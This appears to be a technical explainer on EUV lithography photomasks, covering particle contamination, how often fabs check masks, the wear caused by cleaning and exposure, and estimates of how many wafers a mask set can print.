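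Many of the particles come from inside the scanner. When ASML switched to testing with the EUV light on in 2016, it saw more than 100 times as many. The light creates a hydrogen plasma, which charges particles on nearby surfaces and produces electric fields that can lift them off. Gas can then carry them to the mask. ASML responded with cleaner parts, bursts of gas that flush out loose particles before production, and a steady flow of gas across the front of the mask that sweeps particles past it.

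Loading and unloading also matter, because a charged mask can attract particles. During exposure the back of the mask picks up charge, but its voltage stays at about −3 volts while the scanner's clamp holds it. As the mask moves away from the clamp, the same charge produces a larger voltage, which reaches about −600 volts by the time the mask is outside. ASML found that leaving the EUV light on during unloading let the plasma neutralise most of the charge, which reduced the voltage to about −35 volts.

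TSMC reported a similar improvement in production. In 2020, when it was using EUV masks without pellicles, it said it had cut particles from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits by finding and removing their sources. According to *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024), TSMC later put contamination of its masks in 2023 at a tenth of the 2019 level. TSMC was also improving its own pellicles by then, so the later figure may not describe bare masks alone.

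Some adders do no harm. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues put the smallest damaging particle for the 7-nanometre generation at about 52 nanometres, and a particle on top of the absorber may have little effect on the image. In *Imaging effects of particles on the surface of EUV mask and wafer*, Semaan, Bottiglieri and colleagues (2024) simulated which particle sizes matter for typical patterns, so that fabs could avoid unnecessary cleaning. Fatal particles are therefore less frequent than adders, though finer patterns make smaller particles dangerous. ASML's ultimate aim for its scanners was about one particle larger than 32 nanometres per month.

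### How many wafers one particle can spoil

Suppose one particle lands on the mask per 10,000 wafers, and the fab checks the mask every 1,000 wafers. The particle is equally likely to land at any point between two checks, so on average the fab exposes 500 wafers before it finds the particle. That is 5% of the 10,000 wafers. In general, if r is the number of particles per wafer and n is the number of wafers between checks, the share of wafers exposed with a particle on the mask is about

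r × n / 2

The loss depends on how many chips share the field. A fatal particle ruins every chip on those 500 wafers if the field holds one large processor. If the field holds 25 chips, the particle ruins one of them, or 4%, as AnandTech calculated. Over the full 10,000 wafers, the loss is 5% of the large processors or 0.2% of the small chips.

The 5% loss applies to a single layer. If a processor has ten layers printed with bare EUV masks, and each layer has an independent 5% chance of carrying a fatal defect, only 0.95¹⁰ of the wafers, or about 60%, have no fatal defect, and the fab loses the other 40%. Checking every 100 wafers would cut the loss to 0.5% per layer, or about 5% over ten layers. This helps explain why Chen says that bare masks might need a check every 100 wafers or so.

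*EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) also links bare masks to reports of yields below 70% at leading fabs. Particles could cause losses that large if fabs checked their masks infrequently. But a new process loses chips for many other reasons, so we can't conclude from low yields alone that particles are responsible.

The calculation overstates the loss because it treats every adder as fatal and every affected wafer as lost. A fab that holds its wafers until the check result arrives can rework them. The calculation also assumes that the result arrives at once, which understates the loss if the scanner keeps running. At 140 wafers an hour, a two-hour wait exposes another 280 wafers with the dirty mask.

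### Choosing how often to check

More frequent checks catch particles sooner, but each check uses scanner time, a test wafer and time on an inspection machine. Let k be the cost of one check, measured in wafers' worth of chips, and f the share of chips on each wafer that a particle ruins. The total cost per wafer printed is then

k / n + r × f × n / 2

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval grows, and the second is the loss from particles, which rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

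n = √(2k / (r × f))

With one fatal particle per 10,000 wafers, the best intervals are:

| Cost of one check, in wafers' worth of chips | One large chip per field | 25 chips per field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every 100 wafers | Every 500 wafers |
| 2 | Every 200 wafers | Every 1,000 wafers |
| 8 | Every 400 wafers | Every 2,000 wafers |
| 50 | Every 1,000 wafers | Every 5,000 wafers |

Checking a large-processor mask every 1,000 wafers therefore makes sense only if a check costs as much as 50 ruined wafers. A print check should normally cost far less. If it costs as much as half a wafer, the best interval is 100 wafers, and the combined loss from checks and particles is about 1% of output for that layer.

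The square root makes the best interval fairly insensitive to the exact figures. Quadrupling the cost of a check only doubles the interval. If Micron's assumed rate of one particle per 20,000 wafers is right, the best interval is about 40% longer than at ASML's target rate. The number of chips per field makes a bigger difference. A fab making small chips can wait five times as long between checks as one making large processors, and a memory maker can wait even longer because its chips have spare cells.

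Rework also lengthens the best interval between checks, because printing a layer again costs much less than losing the wafer. But shorter intervals reduce the queue of wafers waiting for a check as well as the risk. A fab that checks every 1,000 wafers would have to hold up to 40 carriers of 25 wafers, and at 140 wafers an hour, the first wafer would wait more than seven hours.

These short intervals are realistic only for print checks. A direct inspection every 100 wafers would keep the mask out of the scanner most of the time. Scheid warned that frequent inspections and the handling they involve stress the mask, and that some contamination may be impossible to remove. A sensible arrangement is to run print checks often and inspect the mask directly when a defect repeats or after a much longer interval.

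### How long requalification takes

Published times mostly cover the inspection step. In 2020, Juschkin and colleagues assumed that inspection takes five hours per EUV mask. Lasertec (2025) released a machine for wafer fabs that inspects masks three times as fast as its 2019 model. The company intends it for incoming masks and periodic checks. If the 2019 model took about five hours per mask, the new one would take about 1 hour 40 minutes.

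Full requalification takes longer. The mask has to go to the inspection machine and may wait in a queue. If it fails, the fab has to clean it, inspect it again and print a test wafer, and a new pellicle adds more steps.

Quicker cleaning can save some of this time. TSMC developed a dry method that removes particles without the water and chemicals used in ordinary cleaning, and automated it in all its 300-millimetre fabs in January 2020. TSMC reported that the duty cycle of its EUV masks, the share of time they are in use, had risen by more than 80% since 2018. If that is a relative increase, the masks were in use less than 56% of the time in 2018, since the new figure can't exceed 100%.

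### Why fabs keep duplicate masks

While a mask is away, the scanner can print another layer or product. That works well in a fab with many products, but in a fab that prints one chip in large volumes, the missing layer would soon delay every later step. Such a fab therefore keeps a duplicate mask for the layer and swaps the two.

Suppose a scanner prints 140 wafers an hour and the fab sends the mask for a five-hour inspection after every 1,000 wafers. The mask prints for about seven hours and is away for at least five, so it is available at most 59% of the time. A second copy could fill the gap. If the fab instead relies on print checks and removes the mask only for cleaning, after every 10,000 wafers or so, the mask prints for about 71 hours between cleanings. If each service took a full day, the mask would still be unavailable a quarter of the time.

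Micron keeps duplicates for this reason, Russell said in 2025. Levinson said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that the number of EUV masks was rising significantly. He attributed this to the growing number of EUV layers, the short lives of the masks, and the need for several masks because of cleaning and qualification. Neither said how many copies a typical layer has.

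Duplicate masks are expensive. AnandTech put the price of an EUV mask at $300,000 in 2021, and Levinson estimated that one costs about six times as much as an older type. Each layer has its own pattern and needs its own spare, so duplicating the masks for ten EUV layers would cost about $3 million. Each copy also needs its own qualification before it prints product and its own record of wafers and cleanings. A fab's extra masks include both stand-ins for masks being serviced and replacements for worn-out ones, and a count of masks doesn't distinguish between them.

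## Wear of EUV masks from exposure and cleaning

EUV masks wear out, so even a fab with duplicates has to replace some of them. Cleaning appears to damage them more than exposure does. Any loss of ruthenium or absorber to a cleaning solution is permanent, while storage in air reverses some of the surface changes caused by EUV light and hydrogen.

### What exposure does to the mask

Hydrocarbon vapours settle on a mask in storage. EUV light then breaks the molecules apart and leaves a film of carbon, which absorbs light and can build up on the sides of the absorber lines. In *EUV mask surface cleaning effects on lithography process performance*, George, Baclea-an and colleagues link such deposits to a loss of contrast and of exposure latitude (the range of doses over which line widths stay within tolerance). Oxygen can also oxidise the ruthenium cap, which lowers the mirror's reflectivity.

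The hydrogen plasma that erodes nanotube pellicles benefits the mask by removing carbon from it and oxygen from its ruthenium. TNO, a Dutch research institute, observed both effects on EBL2, a machine that exposes full-size masks to EUV light in a gas like the scanner's. *Study of EUV reticle storage effects through exposure on EBL2 and NXE* (Jonckheere, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains that EBL2 can deliver the dose of 10,000 wafers in less than a day.

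Exposure can also cause lasting damage. Before TNO's first lifetime test, an EUV mask elsewhere had developed bulges after exposing about 40,000 wafers. In that test, TNO exposed five small areas of a patterned mask. Three received roughly the dose a mask gets from exposing 1,000 wafers on a scanner with a 250-watt source, and the most heavily exposed area received roughly the dose from 10,000.

Afterwards the surface held less carbon and oxygen, and much less of the ruthenium was oxidised. The same happened at a reference spot outside the beam, so the plasma probably acts over a wide area. Line widths changed no more in the exposed areas than elsewhere. The absorber seemed slightly taller, but the difference was smaller than the measurement uncertainty of 0.7 nanometres.

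Reflectivity was lower in rings around the two areas with the highest doses, and the rings matched the outer part of the light beam. TNO hadn't measured reflectivity before the exposure, so it couldn't say how much the mask had lost. It also couldn't tell whether the mirror or the absorber had changed, because the pattern covered both. The line-width results are reassuring up to 10,000 wafers, but that is only a quarter of the exposure at which the other mask had developed bulges.

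Later work on EBL2 found that carbon and ruthenium oxide return when the mask goes back into air, and continue to build up for more than a month. imec saw the effect on its own scanner, where line widths drifted slightly through a batch of wafers as the first exposures gradually cleaned the mask surface. The amount of drift depended on how the mask had been stored. A fab could mistake this drift for permanent wear. Some effects do last longer, however, and Jonckheere and colleagues could still measure local changes in reflectivity after several weeks of storage.

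A pellicle keeps particles off the mask but may interfere with this self-cleaning. Chen cites a Samsung warning that the pellicle slows the hydrogen on its way to the mask surface, so a mask with a pellicle might need cleaning more often than a bare one. Removing the pellicle's mounting studs also leaves glue that only an aggressive clean removes.

Exposure tests are still developing. A session on mask life in *Photomask Technology 2025* (Melvin and Philipsen, 2025), a conference proceedings, includes a first trial on EBL2 of applying a voltage to speed up lifetime tests.

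### How a wet clean works

Rastegar, Eichenlaub and colleagues, in *Particle removal challenges with EUV patterned masks*, described a typical process at SEMATECH in 2010:

1. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 172 nanometres prepares the surface so that water spreads evenly over it.
2. A strong oxidiser breaks down organic dirt. It can be a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide, or water containing ozone.
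3. A mixture of ammonia, hydrogen peroxide and water loosens particles while a nozzle sends sound waves through the liquid at about a million cycles per second. Engineers call this megasonic cleaning. It follows the oxidiser because acidic solutions tend to deposit particles on the mask.
4. Pure water rinses the mask, and the machine spins it dry.

SEMATECH then ran a second, similar round without acid, which usually left the surface cleaner.

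### How cleaning damages the mirror

The ultraviolet step of cleaning can strip the ruthenium cap. If oxygen is present, the light turns some of it into ozone and reactive fragments that oxidise the metal. The most oxidised form, ruthenium tetroxide, boils at 40 degrees Celsius, so it evaporates and thins the cap. Rastegar and colleagues found that 15 cleans with oxygen under the lamp removed the top 1.5 nanometres of a ruthenium layer about 2.5 nanometres thick. Recipes that used only nitrogen left the metal in place and caused little or no loss of reflectivity.

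Small amounts of oxygen may be harmless. Takagi, Anazawa and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the contamination removal capability and multilayer degradation*, found that masks with ruthenium caps lost reflectance when the gas contained 500 parts per million of oxygen. At 45 parts per million, they did about as well as masks with silicon caps, which none of the cleaning conditions affected significantly.

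Oxygen can also ruin the mirror by passing through the ruthenium cap and reacting with the silicon underneath. The resulting silicon oxide takes up more space than the silicon did and pushes the ruthenium off. This happens mainly in the open parts of the pattern, which reflect light to the wafer, because the absorber blocks oxygen elsewhere.

Peeling starts with roughness and fine cracks. *Preserving Printed Wafer CD Stability in High-Frequency EUVL Mask Cleaning* (Wähler, Singh and colleagues, 2011) reports undamaged, cracked and peeling areas on the same mask, so checking one spot could easily miss the damage. A buffer layer under the cap may help. *Ruthenium (Ru) peeling and predicting robustness of the capping layer* (Jang, John and colleagues, 2014) reports that a boron carbide buffer made the structure at least three times as durable as conventional ruthenium.

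In the megasonic step, sound creates bubbles in the liquid, and their collapse can break small features or pit the ruthenium. The German equipment maker SUSS found that settings that damage the pattern on a 193 nm mask don't necessarily pit an EUV mask, and that the choice of liquid matters. SUSS's *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* reports no pits and no CD shift over 50 cleans with the company's preferred chemical. Reflectivity changed by an average of 0.04% per clean over 70 cleans, or 2.8% in total.

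### Why cleaning changes line widths

The sulfuric acid mixture slowly dissolves the tantalum compounds in the absorber, which makes the absorber thinner and its lines narrower, while the ruthenium cap withstands the acid fairly well. Oxygen radicals remove carbon better than the acid does, but they damage ruthenium. A cleaning recipe therefore has to protect both the absorber and the cap.

The damage also varies between absorbers. Nesladek, Schunke and colleagues (2013), in *Investigation of cleaning process induced CD shift at EUV mask*, compared EUV masks with older types and attributed the differences in CD shift to the materials at the surface. They thought each absorber might need its own cleaning process. Samsung and SUSS screened many mixtures for gentler chemicals, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2015) presented the results in *Film loss-free cleaning chemicals for EUV mask lifetime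 elongation*.

Gentle recipes can leave particles behind. In SEMATECH's tests, the ammonia mixture and high-power sound removed only about half of the 28-nanometre silica particles. When the team used the acid mixture first, sound then removed all the particles in the pattern's trenches. The acid step reaches 120 degrees Celsius, and the heat may help loosen the particles.

Inspecting particles with an electron beam can also make them harder to remove. Rastegar and colleagues found that cleaning left behind particles that had been imaged with a strong beam, though it removed nearly all the particles nearby. Over four weeks of repeated imaging and cleaning, the imaged particles merged into a porous layer. A fab may therefore need a harsher clean to remove particles it has inspected this way.

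### Cleaning tests from 2010 to 2016

SEMATECH expected an EUV mask to expose about 50,000 wafers and need up to 100 cleans. To test whether a mask could survive that many, its engineers repeatedly cleaned unpatterned, ruthenium-capped mirrors. Reflectivity fell by about 2% after the first clean, as the ruthenium oxidised, and held steady until the fifth. It then fell again, fastest with ozone, and the loss reached about 6% after 16 cleans. A uniform loss of that size across a mask would require at least 6% more exposure time.

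Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Intel did better with a patterned mask. They cleaned one of two matching masks and regularly printed lines 36 and 40 nanometres wide with both. Eight cleans caused minimal change, and the team continued to 22. George, Chen and colleagues, in *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, reported these results for the 36-nanometre lines after the last clean:

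| Measure | Cleaned mask | Reference mask |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure latitude | 19.1% | 18.8% |
| Depth of focus | 252 nm | 271 nm |
| Roughness of line edges | 3.65 nm | 3.21 nm |

The differences are small compared with the normal variation between tests. A sample mirror also kept its reflectivity through 23 cleans, each using the sulfuric acid mixture followed by ammonia, peroxide and megasonic sound. The recipe had no listed ultraviolet step, which may explain why the mirror lasted better than SEMATECH's. A later test on the same exposure tool reached 33 cleans with minimal degradation.

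*Effect of SPM-based cleaning POR on EUV mask performance* reports a Samsung test that combined 30 acid cleans with 20 exposure cycles on an early EUV scanner. The only significant change, though an important one, was in the critical dimension of the mask pattern. In response, Samsung developed an acid-free cleaning recipe that removed much less of the film.

In an early experiment, HamaTech, a maker of mask-cleaning machines, and imec tested their original cleaning recipe on unpatterned mirrors and patterned masks. After 30 cleans, the mirrors had kept their reflectivity and the lines on the patterned masks had barely changed. But when imec printed wafers with the patterned masks, the printed line width shifted slightly after 4 cleans and severely after 10. The mirror between the lines had cracked and peeled.

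To find the cause, Wähler and colleagues repeated individual cleaning steps ten times and printed wafers after each series. Neither ultraviolet light with pure water nor the megasonic steps caused a significant shift. A hot-water rinse caused a severe shift the first time and a further shift after ten rinses. After the team removed that rinse and stopped using ozone, printed line widths stayed stable from the first clean to the fifteenth, and the lines on the mask changed by less than 0.1 nanometres per clean over 32 cleans.

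That could still add up to 3.2 nanometres on the mask, or 0.8 nanometres on the wafer. Bumps a few nanometres high also showed up under the microscope after 32 cleans. But a single clean with the revised recipe restored the printed line widths of masks contaminated by long use and storage.

SUSS later tried to reach 100 cleans by changing the acidity of the final cleaning solution. After 100 cycles with an acidic solution (pH 4 to 6), the ruthenium cap was peeling at the top and bottom of the test mask but intact in the centre. With a roughly neutral solution, the cap was intact after 30 cycles but peeling by 60. An alkaline solution (pH 10 to 12) caused no peeling in 100 cycles, though one spot became rougher. SUSS had chosen a base with large positive ions, which it expected to slow the passage of oxygen through the cap, so alkalinity may not be the only reason the cap did not peel.

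The 100 cycles in *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* repeated only the final clean, and the test mask had a single pair of silicon and molybdenum layers instead of a full mirror. The paper used electron microscopes to check that the cap was intact, but it gives no measurements of reflectivity, line width or printing after the cleans. The result is encouraging for the ruthenium cap's durability, but it doesn't show that a production mask would still print correctly after 100 complete cleans.

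### What Micron and TSMC found in 2025

Recent results from chip makers are less encouraging. Vineet Nair and colleagues at Micron studied masks with a low-n absorber, a newer type that shifts the phase of the light to improve contrast. According to Chen, a single clean affected the critical dimension and the shape of the absorber's side walls. After 10 cleans, some vulnerable two-dimensional features had lost significant depth of focus and exposure latitude. Two-dimensional features include line ends and corners, which are harder to print than long straight lines.

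Production experience at Micron supports this. In the 2025 Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Micron's Ezequiel Russell, who had no cleaning product to sell, said that EUV masks did not last as long as 193 nm masks and that frequent cleaning shortened their lives. He did not give a number of cleans.

At the 2025 conference, Wang and colleagues at TSMC reported that oxygen from the cleaning environment passed through the ruthenium cap and formed silicon oxide, and that the cap then peeled where no absorber covered it. Researchers had proposed this mechanism by 2013, so the result is most useful as evidence that ruthenium caps still have the same weakness. TSMC was evaluating a new capping layer. Chen's account doesn't give the number of cleans before peeling began.

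### Why the results disagree

| Test | Cleans | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastegar and colleagues | 16 | Unpatterned mirror | About 6% less reflectivity |
| George and colleagues | 22 | Patterned mask | Little change in printing |
| *Effect of SPM-based cleaning POR on EUV mask performance* | 30 | Patterned mask | Critical dimension changed |
| Wähler and colleagues, original recipe | 10 | Patterned mask | Severe shift in printed lines |
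| Wähler and colleagues, revised recipe | 15 | Patterned mask | Printed lines stable after the first clean |
| *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* | 100 | Simplified test mask | Cap intact in alkaline solution |
| Micron, as Chen reports | 10 | Mask with low-n absorber | Weak features lost focus and dose margin |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Keeping the film intact is much easier than keeping the process window usable. HamaTech and imec found that one recipe left plain mirrors unharmed after 30 cleans but spoiled printed line widths within 10. Micron's test was probably the most demanding. The paper's title refers to a "stochastic process window", which normally also requires random printing failures to stay rare.

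Features have also become smaller. The uncertainty in printed line width in the Berkeley test was about 2 nanometres. That was acceptable for a 36-nanometre line, where a 10% tolerance is 3.6 nanometres. For a 16-nanometre line, 10% is only 1.6 nanometres, so the test could have missed a shift large enough to matter today.

In microscope images, the measured width of the mask lines for the 36-nanometre pattern fell from 174.2 to 168.0 nanometres after 22 cleans. George and colleagues noted the decrease but considered it too small to detect in the printed pattern. A production scanner shrinks the mask pattern fourfold, so the decrease would change a printed line by about 1.5 nanometres. However, the lines for the 40-nanometre pattern measured slightly wider after cleaning, so measurement error could account for both changes.

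The newer absorbers are probably more sensitive to lost thickness as well. Light crosses the absorber on the way to the mirror and again on the way back, so its phase changes by roughly

Δφ = 360° × 2(1 − n)d / λ

Here n is the refractive index of the absorber, d its thickness and λ the wavelength. With n at 0.95, a typical value for tantalum compounds, losing 1 nanometre of thickness changes the phase by about 2.7 degrees. At 0.90, typical of a low-n material, the change is about 5.3 degrees. A low-n mask also depends on having the correct phase, so the same loss could harm the image more. This is a reason not to apply the older tests to low-n masks, although it doesn't establish what caused Micron's result.

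Masks from different suppliers can also respond differently to the same cleaning recipe. In one of HamaTech's tests, ten cleans without ozone left one mask within normal daily variation, while a second showed an unacceptable shift. SUSS attributes much of this difference to the mask maker's absorber etch, which can weaken the ruthenium before the first clean.

Most of these experiments also cleaned unused masks many times in a row, whereas a production mask is exposed, stored and handled between cleans. Strong EUV light may make the ruthenium cap react with the silicon below it, which could make the cap easier to peel later, but hydrogen removes some of the oxide that cleaning leaves. Samsung came closer to real use by combining cleaning with exposure, but 20 exposure cycles are few compared with the thousands of wafers that a mask can print between cleans.

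For current masks, Micron's test deserves more weight than the older ones because it used a newer absorber and measured how well the mask printed. Ten cleans is still not a general limit, because the loss affected some features and a fab can sometimes change the pattern or the recipe to protect them. A processor maker might also get more cleans from a similar mask than a memory maker would. Nair says in *Mask-Wafer Co-Optimization for High-NA EUV Readiness in Advanced DRAM* that advanced DRAM allows much less variation than comparable logic chips do, and that the mask typically contributes about 20% of the variation.

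Fabs might also be able to correct for some of the ageing. Chip makers use computer models to predict how a mask will print, and those models usually describe a new mask. *Actualizing EUV mask model during a reticle's life through TEM/EDX analysis* (Jonckheere, Richard and colleagues, 2025) describes imec's work on updating the model as the mask ages, using electron microscopy to measure the mask's layers. An updated model could help a fab adjust the exposure, but it couldn't repair a peeling mirror.

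### TSMC's dry cleaning

If water and chemicals cause most of the wear, a fab can extend a mask's life by using less of them. TSMC has done so since 2018 with its dry method of removing particles. The company says the method saved about 735 tonnes of water and 36 tonnes of chemicals, extended the life of its advanced EUV masks and produced NT$2 billion of benefits (about $70 million at 2020 exchange rates). That total also includes other improvements, so it can't be converted into a number of masks saved.

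TSMC doesn't say how the technique works, how much longer the masks last, or how many dry cleans a mask can take, and it gives no measurements of line width or reflectivity after repeated cleaning. TSMC also cut the number of particles landing on its masks by 99%, so the masks would have lasted longer even if each clean did as much damage as before.

It is also unclear whether the dry method removes carbon, or whether TSMC still uses wet cleaning for stubborn dirt, though the 2025 work on capping layers suggests that wet cleaning remains relevant to the company. The Elec reports that TSMC has since adopted pellicles, so the 2020 results may not describe its current masks.

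### Newer cleaning methods

Another way to avoid chemicals is to lift particles off with an elastomer stamp, a soft rubbery pad that picks them up on contact. The second-prize presentation at the 2025 mask conference covered using this method on particles smaller than 50 nanometres. A stamp could treat one spot without wetting the whole mask, but it would have to leave no residue and avoid damaging the pattern. A fab would also need to know exactly where the particle was first.

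Other researchers are trying to make wet cleaning more effective at lower temperatures. In a 2025 study described in *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week*, they shone light on platinum-based masks during a low-temperature acid clean to remove tin oxide. Some of the tin that the scanner uses to make EUV light reaches the mask. Cleaning under green light at 530 nanometres removed significantly more particles than cleaning in the dark, and brighter light removed even more. The reported results don't cover wear after repeated cleans.

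The next EUV scanners, known as high-NA, will leave less room for mask wear. They raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura explained that depth of focus falls with the square of the numerical aperture. If nothing else changed, depth of focus would drop to 36% of its present value. Micron's Glen Scheid also expected high-NA masks to need thinner absorbers.

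High-NA masks will carry very small assist features, which improve the image of nearby lines without printing themselves. Fujimura said that some engineers want them as narrow as 15 nanometres on the mask. A clean that took half a nanometre off each side would narrow such a feature by about 7%, compared with less than 2% for the 60-nanometre lines that SEMATECH tested in 2010.

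## How many wafers one mask set can print

A 193 nm mask can print hundreds of thousands of wafers. A bare EUV mask can perhaps print 200,000, though that estimate depends on how often the fab cleans the mask and how many cleans the mask survives. Many masks print only a few thousand wafers because the customer needs no more. A fab that needs more can replace each mask as it wears out, so wear does not limit a set to a fixed number of wafers.

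### Wafers per mask in cost models

A mask costs the same however many wafers it prints, so its cost per wafer depends on how many wafers it is assumed to print. Brewer Science, which sells lithography materials, assumed 2,500 wafers per mask, which it called typical, but noted that masks for application-specific chips (ASICs) may print as few as 500. At the company's average figure of $70,000 per mask, each layer adds $28 to the cost of a wafer if the mask prints 2,500 wafers and $140 if it prints 500. The 2,500 figure comes from a 2005 textbook by Harry Levinson.

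Later cost studies used higher figures. *Predicting lithography costs* (Hazelton, Wüest and colleagues, 2008) modelled the cost of printing features of 32 and 22 nanometres, and found that in most cases masks were still a significant part of the cost at 10,000 wafers per mask. This result doesn't show when masks wear out.

The analyst Scotten Jones also used 10,000 "exposures per reticle" in a 2017 cost model of a 7-nanometre fab, published in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. He must have meant wafer passes, because he counted about 110 field exposures per logic wafer. At that rate, 10,000 field exposures would cover only 91 wafers, and the modelled fab made 40,000 wafers a month. The figure was not a wear limit either, because Jones added that 5-nanometre products need more than 10,000 exposures per mask to spread the cost of the set.

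These figures are all assumptions about demand or accounting, and real demand can be far lower. In a 2026 Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Levinson recalled a client whose customer made chips for the military. He pointed out that only 19 B-2 bombers exist, so upgrading the electronics on the whole fleet would take 19 chips plus replacements. One good wafer could supply them all, leaving the masks almost unused.

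### How long 193 nm masks last

The most direct public figure for mask endurance comes from Glen Scheid of Micron. He told a 2024 panel that the company was pushing masks to their limits, with "hundreds of thousands of wafers from a 193i mask", according to Semiconductor Engineering. His wording suggests that Micron keeps its masks until they wear out, but he gave no exact number and didn't say how many times the masks had been cleaned.

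Scheid's figure of "hundreds of thousands" fits the dry-storage studies of 2009 and 2010, in which masks at memory fabs printed up to 300,000 wafers between cleanings. A mask that could do that several times would print more than a million wafers. Because Scheid's figure is lower, something else, such as slow changes in line width, probably ends a mask's life sooner in most cases.

A logic fab may print fewer wafers with the same type of mask, because each mask spends longer in storage and is loaded into the scanner more often.

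### Expert opinion on EUV masks

Chip makers have published much less about how long EUV masks last in production. The figures most often quoted come from annual opinion surveys rather than measurements. The eBeam Initiative, an industry forum that promotes electron-beam technology for making masks and chips, runs the surveys.

In the 2024 survey, 45% of respondents thought an EUV mask without a pellicle lasts less than 40% as long as a 193i mask with one. According to Semiconductor Digest (2024), 33% believed EUV masks last at least three times as long with pellicles as without them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025) reports that a year later, 57% thought pellicles would extend the life of an EUV mask by up to three times.

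The two pellicle results don't show that opinion changed, because one counts people who expect a gain of at least three times and the other counts people who expect a gain of up to three times. Someone who expects a gain of exactly three times belongs in both groups.

Many respondents probably had little direct knowledge of when fabs retire EUV masks. They came from 51 companies, including suppliers of software, equipment and materials as well as chip makers (eBeam Initiative, 2025). Naoya Hayashi said on the 2024 panel that his company, the mask maker DNP, had no data on how long EUV masks last with or without pellicles, because it wasn't yet supplying defect-free EUV masks. He still expected masks without pellicles to have quite short lives because they need more cleaning. Scheid thought the answers varied because respondents' companies were at different stages of adopting EUV.

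### Estimating the life of a bare EUV mask

The lithography commentator Fred Chen has made a rough estimate from two numbers. He assumes that a fab cleans a bare mask every 20,000 wafers, the interval at which Micron expected a new particle to land. He also assumes that the mask lasts for 10 cleans, after which Micron found that some features had lost much of their focus and dose margin. The life of the mask is then about

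20,000 wafers per clean × 10 cleans = 200,000 wafers

At Chen's pace of about 10,000 wafers a week, the mask would last 20 weeks, so the fab would replace it two or three times a year. Counting the wafers printed before the first clean would raise the total to 220,000, but neither input is accurate enough for that difference to matter.

Changing the inputs has a much larger effect:

| Wafers between cleans | 10 cleans | 30 cleans | 100 cleans |
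|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 2,000,000 |

In 2010, SEMATECH expected a mask to last 50,000 wafers with up to 100 cleans, or one clean every 500 wafers (top right corner). If Chen's inputs are right, a mask today lasts four times as long because scanners have become much cleaner, even though it survives only a tenth as many cleans.

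The largest numbers in the table are unlikely. To print two million wafers, an EUV mask would have to outlast the 193i masks that Scheid described, and exposure would probably damage it before cleaning did. One EUV mask developed bulges after about 40,000 wafers.

Even 200,000 may be somewhat high. Chen, citing a 2023 talk by Scheid, also says that optical masks last five times as long as EUV masks. If an EUV mask lasts 200,000 wafers, an optical mask should last a million, which is more than "hundreds of thousands". If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 to 900,000, a fifth of that is 60,000 to 180,000. The survey answers also imply a lower figure, since 40% of 300,000 is 120,000. A range of 50,000 to 200,000 therefore seems more reasonable than any single figure, at least for masks that tolerate about 10 cleans.

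Individual masks would also differ because particles land at random. Suppose particles arrive at an average of one per 20,000 wafers, each one leads to a clean, and the fab retires the mask when the tenth arrives. The average life is 200,000 wafers, but about one mask in ten would print fewer than 110,000 or more than 310,000. In practice, some particles are harmless and need no cleaning, which lengthens the mask's life, and some masks fail for other reasons.

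### What a pellicle changes

Most survey respondents expected a pellicle to extend the life of an EUV mask, but each pellicle replacement can involve cleaning the mask. Chen therefore expects the pellicle's lifetime to determine how often the fab cleans the mask.

If the pellicle lasts 10,000 wafers and the mask tolerates 10 cleans, the mask lasts about 100,000 wafers, half of Chen's estimate for a bare mask. In *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles*, Chen cites a January 2025 report by Global Technology Research that TSMC was reluctant to use EUV pellicles because they needed replacing every three or four days. At 10,000 wafers a week, each pellicle would last about 4,300 to 5,700 wafers, and a mask that tolerates 10 cleans would last about 43,000 to 57,000.

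A pellicle extends the mask's life only if it lasts longer than the usual interval between harmful particles, or if replacing it takes a much gentler clean than removing a particle from the pattern. A much gentler clean is plausible when the old pellicle has kept the mask clean, although removing its glue can require aggressive chemicals. The net effect depends on the pellicle, so the 200,000-wafer estimate can't simply be multiplied by the survey's "up to three times".

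### Replacing worn masks

Without replacements, a mask set would stop working when its first mask failed. If the set had 11 bare EUV masks that each lasted 200,000 wafers on average, and particles arrived at random as before, the first would typically fail after about 110,000 wafers. The other masks would still be usable, and most of the 193 nm masks would have much of their lives left.

In practice the fab orders another copy of the failed mask, so the set lasts as long as the fab can keep buying replacements. Ezequiel Russell of Micron said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* that EUV masks are a recurring cost, not a one-time investment, because they have shorter lives.

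To print W wafers, a fab needs this many copies of each mask over the whole production run:

copies = W ÷ L, rounded up to a whole number

L is the number of wafer passes the mask lasts. The total is the sum of the copies for every mask in the set, counting each mask of a multi-patterned layer separately.

Jones's model of a 5-nanometre process has 70 masks, and he expected 11 or 12 layers to use EUV. Suppose 11 masks are bare EUV masks that last 200,000 wafers each, and the other 59 are 193 nm masks that last 500,000 each. The 500,000 figure is only an example within Scheid's "hundreds of thousands", and some of the 59 would actually be coarser masks for longer wavelengths. The last column shows the total if the EUV masks last only 50,000 wafers each.

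| Wafers needed | EUV masks | 193 nm masks | Total | Total with shorter-lived EUV masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 11 | 59 | 70 | 70 |
| 200,000 | 11 | 59 | 70 | 103 |
| 500,000 | 33 | 59 | 92 | 169 |
| 1,000,000 | 55 | 118 | 173 | 338 |

Even on the shorter estimate, the fab needs only the original 70 masks for the first 50,000 wafers. After that, most of the early replacements are EUV masks, although EUV masks make up less than a sixth of the set. The table uses average mask lives and leaves out duplicates that serve only as stand-ins.

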